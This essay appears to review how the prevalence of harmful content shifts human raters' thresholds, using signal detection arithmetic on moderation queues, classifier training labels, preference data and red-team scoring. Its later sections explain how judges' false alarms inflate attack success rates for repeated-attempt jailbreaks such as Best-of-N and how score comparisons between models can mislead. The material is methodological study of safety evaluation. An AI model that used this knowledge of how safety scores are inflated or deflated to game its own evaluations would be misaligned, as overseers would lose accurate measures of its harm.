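Experienced moderators are still susceptible to some effects of exposure. In *Accuracy prompts protect professional content moderators from the illusory truth effect*, Lin, Savio and colleagues (2024) tested 199 moderators, mostly in India and the Philippines, at TaskUs, a company that reviews content for technology firms. The moderators rated how interesting 16 headlines about COVID-19 were, did an unrelated task, and then rated the accuracy of those headlines and 32 new ones. They rated 48.5% of the repeated headlines as true, compared with 45.3% of the new ones. Repetition had a similar effect on members of the public in both countries, and controlling for job experience barely changed the result.

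Lin and colleagues varied repetition, not prevalence, so their result doesn't show that moderators' thresholds move when harm becomes rarer. But it weakens the argument that people who judge content for a living must be immune to such effects. Repetition may also matter during an attack campaign, when raters see many copies of the same false claim. They may come to believe the claim and pass more of the copies, regardless of how the prevalence of harm affects their threshold.

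In a second experiment, the effect disappeared when moderators rated how accurate the headlines were, instead of how interesting, on first seeing them. Moderators who check claims for accuracy at work may therefore have some protection from it. Focusing people on the judgment they have to make might not prevent a shift caused by prevalence, since people in the dot studies were already thinking about whether each dot was blue.

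### How harm rating differs from the laboratory tasks

The most obvious difference is the written policy. The crowd workers in Beck and colleagues' data had only a short one. Kern, Eckman and colleagues, who collected the labels, report in *Annotation Sensitivity* (2023) that the workers read definitions and examples before they started and could reopen the definitions at any time. Even so, the share of "hate speech" labels ranged from 26.8% to 33.5% depending on how the questions were arranged on the screen. Evidently, a threshold can still move considerably when raters have short definitions. A platform's policy may run to many pages and cover specific cases, but nobody has tested whether that is enough to keep a threshold from moving.

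Harm also has many dimensions, while dots differ only in colour. *Citizen preferences for online hate speech regulation* reports that when people acted in a moderator-like role, both the type and the severity of hateful speech affected their decisions. If raters compare threats only with other threats, their threshold for each kind of harm would depend on how common that kind is, and a fall in the number of threats need not change how they judge insults. However, the proposals in the ethics-board study also differed in kind, and the students' judgments still shifted.

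Raters bring strong opinions to some of these judgments. In *Annotators with Attitudes* (2021), annotators who scored higher on a scale of racist beliefs were less likely to rate anti-Black posts as toxic, and more conservative annotators gave higher toxicity ratings to posts in African American English. *Ideology and free speech values predict content moderation preferences* reports that political views similarly influence what people want done about hateful posts. A view someone has held for years may be harder to shift than a boundary they have just made up between blue and purple. But these results concern differences between people, which can persist even while each person's threshold drifts.

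The best evidence that such beliefs matter comes from judgments of bodies. *Changes in the Prevalence of Thin Bodies Bias Young Women's Judgments* (Devine, Germain and colleagues, 2022) asked 419 young women whether the women in 800 pictures were overweight. As thin bodies went from 50% to 94% of the pictures, participants became more likely to call average bodies overweight. *Changes in the Prevalence of Muscular, but Not Thin, Bodies* (Devine, Germain and colleagues, 2024) ran a similar experiment with 164 young men and pictures of men. As muscular bodies became more common, the men became more likely to call average bodies non-muscular, but their judgments of who was overweight did not shift.

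Albrecht and Spektor summarise these results as a shift for women's bodies but not men's, and suggest that media stereotypes explain the difference. That summary leaves out the shift for men's bodies on muscularity. Other research suggests that judgments of men's weight can shift too. In *Visual body size norms and the under‐detection of overweight and obesity*, people who had looked at pictures of men with obesity chose a larger male body as the upper limit of normal than people who had looked at men of normal weight.

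The evidence for women is mixed too. Clearer Thinking failed to replicate the 2022 result, but *Does repeatedly viewing overweight versus underweight images change perception* reports a comparable shift with a different method. Women trained on underweight images judged about six more images of other women to be overweight than a comparison group did, and those trained on overweight images judged about six fewer. So the body studies don't justify assuming that raters' thresholds stay fixed for any particular kind of harm.

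Raters' long exposure to harmful material could increase the threshold shift by giving it more time to develop, or reduce it by giving raters time to settle into a stable standard. Unlike blue dots, harmful posts can also upset the people who judge them. In *Annotator in the Loop* (2024), annotators reported that toxic content distressed them and reduced the time they were willing to work, and that mixing in positive content helped. Raters may therefore be less tired when harm becomes rarer, and either the reduced fatigue or the changed mix of posts could affect how they judge borderline cases.

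### An adequate test

A good test would vary prevalence, feedback and the detail of the policy together. Prevalence would either stay the same or fall, raters would either get feedback or not, and they would work from either a short definition or a detailed policy with examples. Raters would be split equally into eight groups, one for each combination. They should be professionals, and the work should last several weeks.

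Suppose each rater judges 300 posts a day for four weeks. In the first week, 20% of every rater's posts are harmful. In the second week, prevalence falls to 2% for half of the groups and stays there, so each rater in those groups sees six harmful posts a day. The experimenters should remove the same proportion of mild and severe harmful posts. Otherwise they would change the severity of the harmful posts along with their number, and a shift in the raters' threshold could come from either.

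A panel of policy experts would have to label all the posts beforehand to define prevalence and supply the feedback. The experts should label a fixed mix of posts in different random orders, so that drift in their own thresholds doesn't systematically affect the labels.

Each rater would also see 15 probe posts a day from a fixed set of 60, so each probe would return every four working days. The probes should be borderline posts that the panel judges just short of harmful, because if half of them counted as harmful, they alone would bring prevalence to 2.5%, above the intended 2%. Raters would get no feedback on probes. In the groups with feedback, the experimenters should also withhold it on some ordinary posts so that raters can't identify the probes by the missing feedback.

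The failed body-size replication shows why the probes matter. The original shift was strongest for five images classed as overweight, a category that the design made rare. If the computer drew evenly from that category, each participant in the increasing-prevalence group would have seen those five images only four or five times in total during the last 450 trials. A fixed set of probes prevents this shortage because raters see the same number of borderline posts at every prevalence.

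Seeing the same probe repeatedly could change how harmful it seems, although comparison with the stable groups would reveal any change that prevalence did not cause. Raters might also remember an earlier answer and repeat it, which would hide a shift. Gailit and colleagues' annotators recognised some texts after four months but had forgotten the scores they had given, whereas four days may be too short to forget. The experimenters should therefore add borderline posts that each rater sees only once, and randomly assign which raters see each post early and which see it late.

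Each rater should see each day's posts in a different random order. Each probe would then follow mild posts for some raters and severe posts for others, and its position in the day would also vary. This would separate the effect of recent posts from that of fatigue, which Beck and colleagues could not do with their data.

With 16 raters in each group, or 128 in all, the test would have about an 80% chance of detecting a threshold shift of 0.4 that occurs only without feedback. Devine and colleagues' younger adults showed a shift of about that size on the ethics task, and it would move a probe's flag rate from 50% to 66% or 34%. The 80% figure assumes that raters' flag rates on the probes also change for unrelated reasons, with a standard deviation of 15 points. Detecting a shift half as large would take about four times as many raters, and so would reliably testing whether a detailed policy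 reduces the shift only when raters get no feedback.

Probes at the start of the day would be especially informative, because raters are rested and have not yet read any of that day's posts. If the groups already differ then, the change in threshold has lasted overnight. A difference that appears only later in the day is probably a passing response to recent items or a result of tiredness.

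## Whether a moving threshold is a mistake

An experiment like that could show whether raters' thresholds move, but not whether they should. Levari and colleagues treat a shift as an error. But under signal detection theory, raters should set a higher threshold when harm is rare, at least if their goal is accuracy.

### The case for a fixed threshold

The argument for a fixed threshold has three premises. A harm policy describes a kind of content, such as credible threats or instructions for making a weapon. Whether a post is of that kind depends on the post and its context, not on what else is in the queue that day. The rater's job is to report whether it is. If all three are true, a post should get the same rating whether harmful content is common or rare.

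The second premise underlies Levari and colleagues' view that the standard for ripe fruit can be relative but the standard for a felony or a tumour can't. Levari (2018), in *Your brain is always looking for problems, according to new research*, adds that "fancy" can reasonably mean one thing in Paris, Texas, and another in Paris, France. But a neighbourhood-watch volunteer who judges crime by comparison will start reporting jaywalkers once burglaries become rare, and may never notice that the watch has reduced crime.

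Fairness is another reason to keep the threshold fixed. Two people who post the same insult should get the same treatment, even if a rater sees one post among mild content and the other among vicious content. Leibovitch (2016), in *Relative Judgments*, found a similar inconsistency in courts. Cases were randomly assigned to judges, and judges treated a case more severely when the rest of their caseload was milder. Leibovitch (2017), in *Punishing on a Curve*, argues that this effect helps explain why juvenile courts, which reformers set up to rehabilitate adolescents, have often been more punitive than adult courts.

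Leibovitch also recounts a study from the 1930s in which doctors examined 389 children to decide whether they needed their tonsils out. Children cleared by one doctor went to a second, and those cleared again went to a third. Each doctor recommended surgery for about half of the children they saw. The doctors may simply have disagreed a great deal, but the same pattern would appear if each of them looked for the worst half of whatever group came in. A rater who reviews what a filter lets through is in a similar position, because the filter has already removed the clearest cases.

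One could object that severity is always relative. Leibovitch accepts this for criminal law, where a punishment is proportionate only in comparison with other punishments, and says the crucial question is "Relative to what?" For a harm policy, the sensible comparison is with the full range of content the policy covers, which stays the same when a filter changes what one rater sees.

### The case for demanding more evidence

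The third premise is weaker, because raters often can't tell whether a post is harmful. The policy may define a threat without specifying how sure a rater must be before labeling an ambiguous message as one. A rater can therefore keep the definition fixed and still change how much evidence they require.

Suppose a message contains a phrase that is four times as common in real threats as in harmless messages. If half the messages in the queue are threats, the odds that this one is a threat are 4 to 1, or 80%. If only 5% are threats, the odds start at 1 to 19, and the phrase raises them to 4 to 19, or about 17%. A rater who wants to make as few errors as possible should flag the message at 50% prevalence and pass it at 5%. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Prior-Shift Adaptation* (2021), a paper on adjusting classifiers, applies the same reasoning to disease outbreaks, during which a classifier's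 results should change to reflect how common the disease has become.

This argument supports raising the threshold when harm becomes rare, not the widening that Levari and colleagues found. Treating a miss as worse than a false alarm lowers the best threshold at every prevalence, but that threshold still rises as harm becomes rarer. If prevalence fell from 50% to 5%, lowering the threshold would be right only if misses had also become more than nineteen times as bad, relative to false alarms, as they were before.

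A filter that removes blatant harm can create an exception, because the harmful items that remain look milder. If a filter cut prevalence from 50% to 40% and d′ from 2 to 1, the most accurate threshold would fall slightly, from 1 to 0.9. It would fall because the harmful items look milder, not because they are rarer. If prevalence fell to 5% with the same loss of d′, the most accurate threshold would be far above 1.

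The argument also requires raters to know the true prevalence, and their recent experience is a poor guide to it. In a randomly ordered queue where 5% of posts are harmful, a run of 20 posts has about a 36% chance of containing no harmful posts. If raters' thresholds follow the last few items, as Wilson's model implies, the thresholds will often shift because of chance.

Finally, the argument works best when raters are unsure what a post means rather than what the policy covers. Knowing the prevalence may help them find the policy's threshold at first, since a rater who flags far more than the expected share may have set it too low. Once they know the threshold, a later fall in prevalence gives them no reason to move it.

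### Limited attention

A team that can't review everything needs to know which posts are worst, and that is a relative judgment. Leibovitch similarly argues that when prison space is limited, a justice system has to sort offenders by the danger they pose.

Suppose senior reviewers have time for 100 of the 1,000 posts that arrive each day. If 500 of the posts are harmful, the reviewers can spend all their time on severe cases. If only 50 are harmful, at least half of the posts they review will be harmless. The cut-off for review is lower when harm is rare, and lowering it is a sensible use of the reviewers' time.

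The need to ration attention, unlike the wish to avoid errors, can justify a lower cut-off, but only for deciding which posts get a second look. Raters don't have to label the extra posts harmful, and doing so would make it harder for the team to see that harm had declined. Ranking also requires comparing all of the day's posts, and each rater sees only some of them. The team can rank them better using severity scores that mean the same thing every day.

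### Counting prevalence twice

It makes sense for a moderator to take prevalence into account when their decision is final. Labels for training a classifier are different, because the developer may adjust for prevalence later.

Harmful examples are often scarce, so a developer may discard most of the harmless ones until the classes are equal in size. The classifier then learns as if half of all content were harmful, and the developer has to correct its output for the actual prevalence in use. *Shift Happens* (2021) gives this kind of resampling as an example of a "prior probability shift", which Bayes' theorem can correct. If 5% of the content in use is harmful, the correction divides the classifier's odds of harm by 19.

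Suppose a queue of 10,000 messages contains 500 harmful ones. The ambiguous phrase appears in 200 of the harmful messages and 950 of the harmless ones. The raters know harm is rare, so they require more evidence before flagging a message. They flag all 300 harmful messages without the phrase, but only 50 of the 200 with it, because only those 50 have context that makes the threat plain. The table compares their labels with labels that match the policy exactly.

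| | Labels that match the policy | Labels from the cautious raters |
|---|---|---|
| Share of "harmful" messages with the phrase | 200 of 500 (40%) | 50 of 350 (14%) |
| Share of "harmless" messages with the phrase | 950 of 9,500 (10%) | 1,100 of 9,650 (11%) |
| Odds of harm learned from equal classes | 4 to 1 | 1.25 to 1 |
| Estimated chance of harm after correction to 5% | 17% | 6% |

The raters gave the phrase a lower rating because harm was rare, and the correction lowers it again for the same reason. The classifier then estimates a 6% chance of harm when the true figure is 17%. If an attack campaign then made half of all messages harmful, the classifier would estimate 56% instead of 80%, because the labels would still reflect the raters' lower ratings.

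Correcting for prevalence with Bayes' theorem can't fix this. *Label Shift Estimation With Incremental Prior Update* (2026) explains that such corrections assume the items in each class have the same characteristics in training and in use. That assumption fails if "harmful" in the training data means "harmful enough to flag in a mild queue". If raters lower their threshold, harmless posts enter the harmful class, and the correction doesn't remove them. These conclusions follow from arithmetic, and nobody seems to have measured how large the problem is in real harm labels.

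Raters who kept a fixed threshold suited to a balanced queue would wrongly flag many of the 950 harmless messages. But if their sensitivity also stayed the same, their hit and false alarm rates would not change, so a developer could measure those rates once and allow for them in every queue.

Forensic scientists have to avoid a similar kind of double counting. Authorities in the field advise them to report how strongly the evidence favours one explanation over another, and to let the court judge how likely each explanation was before considering that evidence. If the expert has already factored in that prior likelihood, the court may count it again.

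### Learning the standard from the cases

All these arguments assume that somebody already knows what the standard should be. Sometimes people learn what it should be only by looking at cases, and then their later judgments may be better than their earlier ones.

Shankar, Zamfirescu-Pereira and colleagues (2024), in *Who Validates the Validators?*, saw this in nine practitioners who used language models at work. The participants graded a model's attempts to list the entities, such as companies, named in 100 tweets. They needed criteria to grade the outputs but worked out those criteria partly by grading, which Shankar and colleagues call criteria drift. Five of the nine wanted to add criteria when they saw new kinds of bad output, and the same five reinterpreted their existing criteria. Several went back to change earlier grades.

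Shankar and colleagues describe a participant who twice marked an output as bad only to be consistent with earlier grades. They remark that this may be good labelling practice but doesn't capture what the person wants. This is a fair objection to asking for consistency above all else, since a rater who starts with a poor standard will then keep it.

Still, not every change of criteria is an improvement. Two participants at first failed any output that listed something other than a proper noun. After seeing how much the outputs varied, they wanted to pass outputs whose entries were mostly proper nouns. They may have realised that a mostly correct list was good enough for the task. Or they may have come to expect less because so many outputs fell short, much as people in Levari and colleagues' Study 5 called fewer dots blue once blue was common. Shankar and colleagues did not vary the share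 of bad outputs, so their study can't separate these explanations. They doubt that more time would have settled the criteria, because the participants kept adapting them to the outputs they saw.

The participants were also free to decide what counted as a good output. A contractor who rates harm, however, applies someone else's standard. Finding a flaw in that standard gives them a reason to report it, not to start applying their own version.

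### Concept creep

Whole societies also change what they count as harmful. The psychologist Nick Haslam named this concept creep, which *Concept Creep and Psychiatrization* (Haslam, Tse and De Deyne, 2021) defines as the gradual expansion of the meaning of harm-related concepts. In the 1970s, "bullying" meant aggression among children that was intentional, repeated and aimed at someone with less power. It later came to cover new kinds of behaviour, such as aggression at work or online (which Haslam calls horizontal creep), and milder behaviour (vertical creep). *Have the concepts of ‘anxiety’ and ‘depression’ been normalized or pathologized?* describes vertical creep as a lowered threshold, for instance when people no longer require behaviour to be repeated before they call it bullying.

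Haslam has suggested that falling rates of violence may be one cause of concept creep, which would make it similar to the effect in the dot studies, but slower. Growing sensitivity to suffering is another possible cause. Haslam considers the effects of concept creep mixed. Counting neglect as abuse helps people recognise a real problem, but broad concepts can also trivialise severe harm and restrict what people feel able to say. Levari and colleagues take no position on whether such expansions are good. Speerforck and colleagues also leave open whether to try to stop the concept of mental illness from widening, since a wider concept might encourage people to seek help but also increase demand for mental health services.

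Written criteria may be harder to stretch than everyday words. Haslam and colleagues cite a meta-analysis of studies that diagnosed the same people under successive editions of the American manual of mental disorders, from 1980 to 2013. It found no general loosening of the criteria, although some diagnoses, including autism, expanded. This is only roughly comparable to harm rating, because the studies tested the criteria and not whether clinicians' use of them changed between editions.

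Kitsik (2025), in *Conceptual inflation, communication and understanding, and collective attention*, argues that widening such concepts matters mainly for how a community divides its attention among problems, because people can usually find words for the finer distinctions anyway. If so, a community that has dealt with the worst harassment could reasonably decide to act on milder forms. A platform could do the same once its moderators have time to enforce a stricter rule.

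### Changing the policy on purpose

Medicine has deliberately widened its idea of harm. *Progress and Challenges for Patient Safety* (Vincent and Amalberti, 2016) describes how hospitals once regarded many infections as an unfortunate side effect of treatment. As researchers learned how infections spread and could be prevented, patients and professionals stopped accepting them. The number of events that count as safety problems has grown, but Vincent and Amalberti stress that this does not mean care has become less safe. Several countries also publish lists of "never events", such as surgery on the wrong part of the body. *Safety in healthcare is a moving target* (Vincent and Amalberti, 2018) describes these lists as an assertion that certain failures cannot be tolerated.

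A recorded revision of a harm policy has a date and a stated reason, and it applies to every rater at once. When raters' thresholds shift unnoticed, the timing and size of the shift vary from rater to rater, and nobody has to defend it. If Levari's neighbourhood watch votes to start reporting dogs without leashes, its members can argue about the decision and reverse it, but if one volunteer starts calling the police about dogs without a vote, the others may conclude that crime is rising.

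A team that revises its harm policy also knows which older judgments it needs to redo. Shankar and colleagues compare their participants to teachers who update a marking scheme partway through a pile of assignments and then regrade the earlier ones. Suppose raters flag 20% of posts both before and after a policy becomes stricter. If they re-rate the older posts under the new policy and flag 30%, the team knows that harm has fallen by a third. If the raters' threshold had shifted unnoticed, the team would see 20% both times and have no obvious reason to have the older posts re-rated.

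Writing a change down doesn't make it a good one. Policy writers may read the same increasingly mild posts as the raters, and their sense of what is serious may shift too. If they record a reason, such as evidence that a certain kind of insult drives people off the platform, others can check it. If their only reason is that these posts now seem worse than they used to, they should compare the posts with ones from before harm became rare.

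## What a moving threshold does to safety labels, red-team scores and preference data

A safety team sees its raters' labels, the scores it computes from those labels, and the answers the raters prefer, but not the raters' thresholds. Signal detection theory predicts how all three would change if the threshold moved, but nobody seems to have measured the effect in a working safety team. The results for a rater with a d′ of 2 are therefore calculations, while the figures for real raters and models are measurements from the papers named with them.

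### The flag rate

A rater flags some items that are harmful and some that are not, so

flag rate = p × hit rate + (1 − p) × false alarm rate

where p is the prevalence. *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* (2026) calls this the classical misclassification relationship, and Rogan and Gladen used it in 1978 to estimate prevalence from imperfect tests. The table applies it to 10,000 items, of which 500 are harmful.

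| Threshold | Harmful items flagged | Harmless items flagged | Flag rate | Share of flags that are wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.7 (lowered) | 452 | 2,299 | 28% | 84% |
| 1 (fixed) | 421 | 1,507 | 19% | 78% |
| 2.47 (raised) | 160 | 64 | 2% | 29% |

In every row, 5% of the items are truly harmful. Most of the difference between the rows comes from harmless items, because there are 19 times as many of them as harmful ones. Lowering the threshold from 1 to 0.7 catches 31 more harmful items and wrongly flags 792 more harmless ones.

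Small shifts in the threshold can change the flag rate more than real changes in the prevalence of harmful content. With the threshold fixed at 1, each extra percentage point of prevalence raises the flag rate by 0.68 points, the difference between the hit rate and the false alarm rate. Lowering the threshold by 0.1 raises the flag rate by about 2.5 points, as much as a rise of nearly four points in prevalence.

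Suppose the share of harmful content halves, from 10% to 5%. If the threshold stays at 1, the flag rate falls only from 23% to 19%, which understates the improvement. If the threshold also drops by 0.13, the flag rate stays at 23% and the team sees no improvement. A drop of 0.13 is about a third of the shift that younger adults showed on the ethics task in Devine and colleagues' study. If the threshold instead rises to 1.4, the flag rate halves, which matches the true change by coincidence, and any higher threshold exaggerates the improvement.

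### A filter that changes what raters see

*Supporting Human Raters with the Detection of Harmful Content* describes a trial in which a language model and human raters both judged a sample of 2,700 user reports from a Google review queue over 30 days. Google did not act on the model's decisions. The researchers estimated that the model could have removed 41.5% of the reports from the human queue while still sending 95.1% of the harmful ones to human raters.

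About 10% of the reports in that queue were harmful. If the model filtered 1,000 reports from it, it would remove 415, including about five harmful ones. The raters would see the other 585, of which about 95 would be harmful, so prevalence would rise from 10% to 16%. In a hypothetical queue that started at 5%, prevalence would rise to about 8%.

The trial did not test whether raters' thresholds would move in response, and theories differ on the direction. Raters would lower their threshold if they behave like people searching luggage, but raise it if they judge posts by comparing them with one another.

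Installing the filter could change the team's figures even if no threshold moved. Without the filter, a rater with a d′ of 2 and a threshold of 1 would flag 227 of the 1,000 reports. If the 415 removed reports were no easier to judge than the rest, the rater would have flagged about 69 of them, nearly all by mistake. A team that counted the removed reports as harmless would see its flag rate fall from 23% to 16%. The real drop should be smaller, because the filter removes the reports that are most clearly harmless.

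The 95.1% figure also depends on the raters' threshold, because the researchers counted a report as harmful if human raters working through the unfiltered queue said it was. If the raters changed their threshold after the filter went live, the model's recall (the share of harmful reports it passes on) would change without any change to the model.

A filter can also push prevalence down. The same paper simulated queues in which half of the comments were harmful, using 50,000 comments that Google's raters had already labelled. In one simulation, the model removed comments it classified as harmless and passed on at least 95% of the harmful ones. In another, it sent comments it classified as harmful with high confidence straight to enforcement, and at least 95% of those were harmful. The paper reports how much the model removed in each case, and the table shows the implied prevalence among the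 comments left to human raters.

| Policy | Prevalence after the model removes harmless comments | Prevalence after the model escalates harmful comments |
|---|---|---|
| Hate speech | 88% | 29% |
| Violent extremism | 87% | 15% |
| Harassment | 87% | 34% |
| Election misinformation | 99% | 0.3% |

Raters on the four policies would start with the same prevalence of harmful comments but see very different prevalences after escalation. Those handling election misinformation would then see about three harmful comments per thousand. This is roughly the rate of cancer in breast screening, where radiologists missed far more cancers than they did in the laboratory.

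In a separate pilot, the model highlighted words that might break a rule. Over two weeks, raters' recall was 9 percentage points higher than in the previous two weeks, and their precision, the share of their flags that were correct, was 11 points higher. A lower threshold would raise recall but reduce precision, so the raters probably became better at telling harmful content from harmless. But precision also depends on prevalence. For a rater with a d′ of 2 and a threshold of 1, precision would rise by 11 points if prevalence went from 10% to 15%, so the comparison is fair only if prevalence was similar in both periods.

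### Labels that train classifiers

Google's raters also label the data that trains its abuse classifiers, so a shift in their threshold could affect those classifiers even after the queue in which it happened is finished. In the example of 10,000 items, lowering the threshold to 0.7 puts 2,299 harmless items into the "harmful" class, along with 452 harmful ones. A classifier trained on those labels would learn to flag content that the policy allows. Raising the threshold to 2.47 puts 340 of the 500 harmful items into the "harmless" class, and the classifier would learn to pass similar items. If the developer then adjusts the classifier for the rarity of harm, the results will account for prevalence twice, once through the labels and once through the adjustment.

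Developers often train on labels from several months, which creates another problem. For example, raters who flag a borderline post half the time when their threshold is 1 will flag it 62% of the time once the threshold drops to 0.7. Newer posts then get more "harmful" labels than equally borderline older ones. Features that distinguish newer posts, such as recent slang or the latest chatbot's phrasing, will be associated with harm in the training data, and the classifier could learn to treat them as signs of harm.

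The classifier may also filter the raters' next queue. If it has learned a lower threshold, it will send more borderline posts to enforcement and leave the raters with milder content. On the comparison account, this would lower the raters' threshold again, and their new labels would lower the classifier's threshold after retraining. On the low-prevalence account, the milder queue would raise the raters' threshold, which would partly undo the classifier's error at the next retraining. Both outcomes are predictions, and the first depends on the developer retraining the classifier on the new labels without checking them against older ones.

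A team can miss such errors if it uses the same labeller for training and testing. In *Curriculum Learning for Safety Alignment* (2026), the language model GPT-4o-mini both cleaned the training data and produced every harmful-response rate. If its threshold had been too high, it would have left unsafe examples in the training data and passed similar replies in the test. The researchers recognised this risk and checked the model's labels against human labels.

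### Two models, two queues

Red teams usually report an attack success rate, the share of attacks judged to have drawn harmful output from a model. Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues (2026) argue in *Comparison requires valid measurement* that many comparisons of these rates are unsound. One of their reasons is the flag-rate formula, which implies that two equally safe models can get different scores if the judge, whether a person or a program, makes different errors on each.

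They give a hypothetical example in which attacks truly succeed half the time against both of two systems, and the judge is right 80% of the time on each. The judge's scores put the attack success rate at 46% for the first system and 60% for the second. These figures imply hit rates of 76% and 90%, and false alarm rates of 16% and 30%. In the signal detection model, d′ is nearly the same for the two systems (1.7 and 1.8), but the threshold is 0.99 for the first and 0.52 for the second. The scores therefore differ almost entirely because the judge applies a lower threshold to the second system.

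Prevalence could cause this kind of difference when one model is safer than the other. Suppose 30% of one model's replies and 5% of the other's are harmful, and raters have a d′ of 2. The table compares the scores the models would get.

| Raters' thresholds | Score of the 30% model | Score of the 5% model | Gap in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 for both models | 36.3% | 19.3% | 17.1 |
| Separate queues: 1 for the 30% model, 0.7 for the 5% model | 36.3% | 27.5% | 8.8 |
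| Separate queues: 1.42 and 2.47, the most accurate for each | 26.9% | 2.2% | 24.7 |
| Mixed queue: 0.7 for both models | 44.0% | 27.5% | 16.5 |

In the first row, false alarms shrink the difference between the models even though no rater's threshold moves. The first model is six times as harmful as the second but scores less than twice as high. If the safer model's raters lower their threshold to 0.7, the remaining gap shrinks by about half. If they lower it to about 0.43, the two models get the same score.

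In the third row, each model's raters maximise accuracy, and the gap is close to the true 25 points. But the ratio is too high, with the first model appearing twelve times as harmful as the second. The safer model's raters miss two thirds of its harmful replies, so its score is less than half the true rate.

If the same raters judge both models in one randomly ordered queue, any shift in their threshold affects both scores. The gap is then

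(30% − 5%) × (hit rate − false alarm rate)

The second factor is 0.68 at a threshold of 1 and 0.66 at 0.7, so the gap hardly changes between the first row and the last. Each score still rises by about eight points, so a mixed queue protects the comparison between the models better than it protects their scores. A large shift would also shrink the gap. At a threshold of 2.47, the second factor is only 0.31 and the gap is about eight points. But the more harmful model still scores higher at any shared threshold, as long as raters are equally good at judging both models.

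*I would rather quit NLP than read another paper like this* (2026) reports a flag rate that moved between batches, though on a harmless topic. Two people marked which uses of antithesis in research papers they found annoying. One marked 5.6% of the examples from 2026 papers in the first batch and 10.0% in the second, labelled on a different day. Within each batch, the rate stayed level. Because the examples came in random order, according to the paper, this drift should affect comparisons between groups less than absolute rates. It is unclear whether the annotator's threshold moved. When the annotator labelled 80 examples again, two changed to "annoying" and none changed the other way, too few to distinguish a shift from chance.

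Much smaller threshold shifts matter when models are similar. Anthropic reported in September 2026 that its model Mythos 5.1 performed about as well as Mythos 5 in multi-turn safety tests. If one model's replies were harmful 3% of the time and another's 2%, their scores at a common threshold of 1 would differ by 0.7 points. Lowering the threshold by 0.03 for the safer model would erase that difference.

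Developers also change their tests as models improve. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) says the company built harder safety tests from cases its existing models handled poorly, because the earlier tests had become too easy. It warns that scores from earlier cards are generally not comparable because policies, graders and datasets change. If people grade the replies, a harder test also means that they once again see many failures. Their threshold could move again when the test changes, and the team would have trouble separating the two effects.

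### Repeated attacks and clean results

A shift in raters' threshold has a larger effect when an attacker gets many tries. Chouldechova and colleagues point out that some published rates count an attack as successful if any one of several hundred replies is harmful, while others judge a single reply. An attack that works 1% of the time has a 98% chance of succeeding at least once in 392 tries.

False alarms accumulate in the same way. Suppose a model gives 50 harmless replies to the same request, and the rater judges each one independently. With a threshold of 2.47, the rater has a 0.7% chance of wrongly flagging any one reply and a 29% chance of wrongly flagging at least one. If the threshold drops by 0.3, these chances rise to 1.5% and 53%. A shift that adds less than one percentage point to the score for single replies could therefore nearly double the apparent success rate of an attack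 that never works.

*A Coin Flip for Safety* (2026) found that automated judges inflate scores for this kind of attack. The researchers tested Best-of-N, which tries up to 10,000 variants of a request and keeps the reply that a judge rates most harmful. Much of its apparent success came from replies that the judge had wrongly flagged as harmful. These errors came from software, so they are not evidence about human thresholds, but human false alarms would inflate the score in the same way if people judged every attempt.

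A raised threshold causes a different problem when harm is rare. In *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, Kaur (2026) calculates how much evidence a test with no harmful outputs provides. With 520 prompts, such a result is about 14 times as likely if the model's harm rate is 0.5% as it is if the rate is 1%, which is good evidence for the lower rate.

Kaur notes that these rates depend on the scoring rule, so a stricter judge who flags borderline outputs raises the measured harm rate even if the model hasn't changed. Likewise, a more lenient judge would lower it. If raters with a threshold of 2.47 catch 32% of harmful outputs, and a second reviewer clears their false alarms but doesn't check what they passed, the measured rates would be 0.32% and 0.16%. Finding no harmful outputs in the same 520 prompts would then be only 2.3 times as likely under the safer possibility, so it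 would be much weaker evidence that the model was safe.

### People who check automated graders

Language models now do much of this scoring, and a model that grades each reply separately can't compare it with the previous one. But researchers judge these models by how well they agree with human raters, who grade replies one after another. A shift in the raters' threshold can therefore affect which model researchers choose and their estimate of its errors.

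In *A Coin Flip for Safety*, people labelled only the replies that a judge had already flagged as harmful. They didn't have to read as many refusals, but the prevalence of harm in what they read depended on the judge. They agreed that 1,437 of the 6,642 replies were harmful, or 22%. The researchers then corrected attack success rates by multiplying them by the judge's precision, which is the share of its flags that people agreed with. If a judge reported 60% success and people agreed with 22% of its flags, the corrected rate would be 13%. If those people had used a lower threshold and agreed with 30% of the flags, it would be 18%.

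The paper's labelling process had some protection against inconsistency. The researchers defined five levels of compliance and hired labellers who had passed a quiz on ten examples. When they reviewed 90 of the labellers' assignments, they found 95% agreement on whether a reply was harmful. Such a review would catch a large difference between the labellers and the researchers, but not a shift that both groups shared.

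The title also needs some context. The researchers tested four judges on an equal mix of harmful and harmless replies, and the judges did little better than chance. But another judge had already mislabeled all the harmless replies as harmful, so they were harder to classify than typical harmless replies. The four judges should be more accurate on ordinary output.

Other teams check their graders on smaller samples with an even higher share of harmful replies. *Curriculum Learning for Safety Alignment* tested its grader, GPT-4o-mini, on 200 replies, 112 of which people labelled unsafe. The grader matched the human labels on 93% of the replies. It missed 13 unsafe replies and wrongly flagged one safe reply, so the researchers concluded that their harmful-response rates were slightly too low.

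This conclusion depends on how common unsafe replies are. The grader missed 11.6% of the unsafe replies and wrongly flagged 1.1% of the safe ones. If those error rates stayed the same and only 5% of replies were unsafe, it would flag 5.5% of all replies and overstate the harm. The two kinds of error cancel out when about 9% of replies are unsafe. That figure is very rough because the sample contained only one false alarm, but a grader that underreports harm in a test sample might still overreport it for a safer model.

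*Single Canonical Prompts Underestimate LLM Safety's Surface-Form Sensitivity* (2026) had a person label 185 replies, with unsafe ones deliberately overrepresented. The person couldn't see the automated grader's labels but agreed with them closely (Cohen's κ, a measure of agreement beyond chance, was 0.86). Including more unsafe replies gives a better estimate of how many the grader misses, but it also means the person saw a higher share of unsafe replies than the full set contains. If prevalence shifts people's thresholds, their agreement with the grader could be lower on the full set.

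Overall agreement can also hide differences between kinds of harm. *Who Judges the Judges?* (2026) compared automated judges with reference labels on 35,508 replies to rewritten Chinese prompts. Rewriting the prompts increased disagreement in 45 of 49 combinations of judge and harm category, and the judges differed in how they traded misses against false alarms. A single agreement figure could likewise hide a shift in a human panel's threshold for only one category.

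Teams can correct a flag rate for a grader's known errors, but *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (2026) notes that reusing one set of human labels for several models assumes those errors stay the same. *Causal Judge Evaluation* (2025) found that one correction method was off by up to 14 points when the labelled sample had a different share of positive cases.

### Choosing between two answers

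Preference data can avoid some of these problems. AI developers often show a rater two answers to the same request and ask which is better or less harmful, so the rater doesn't need to decide whether either is harmful enough to flag.

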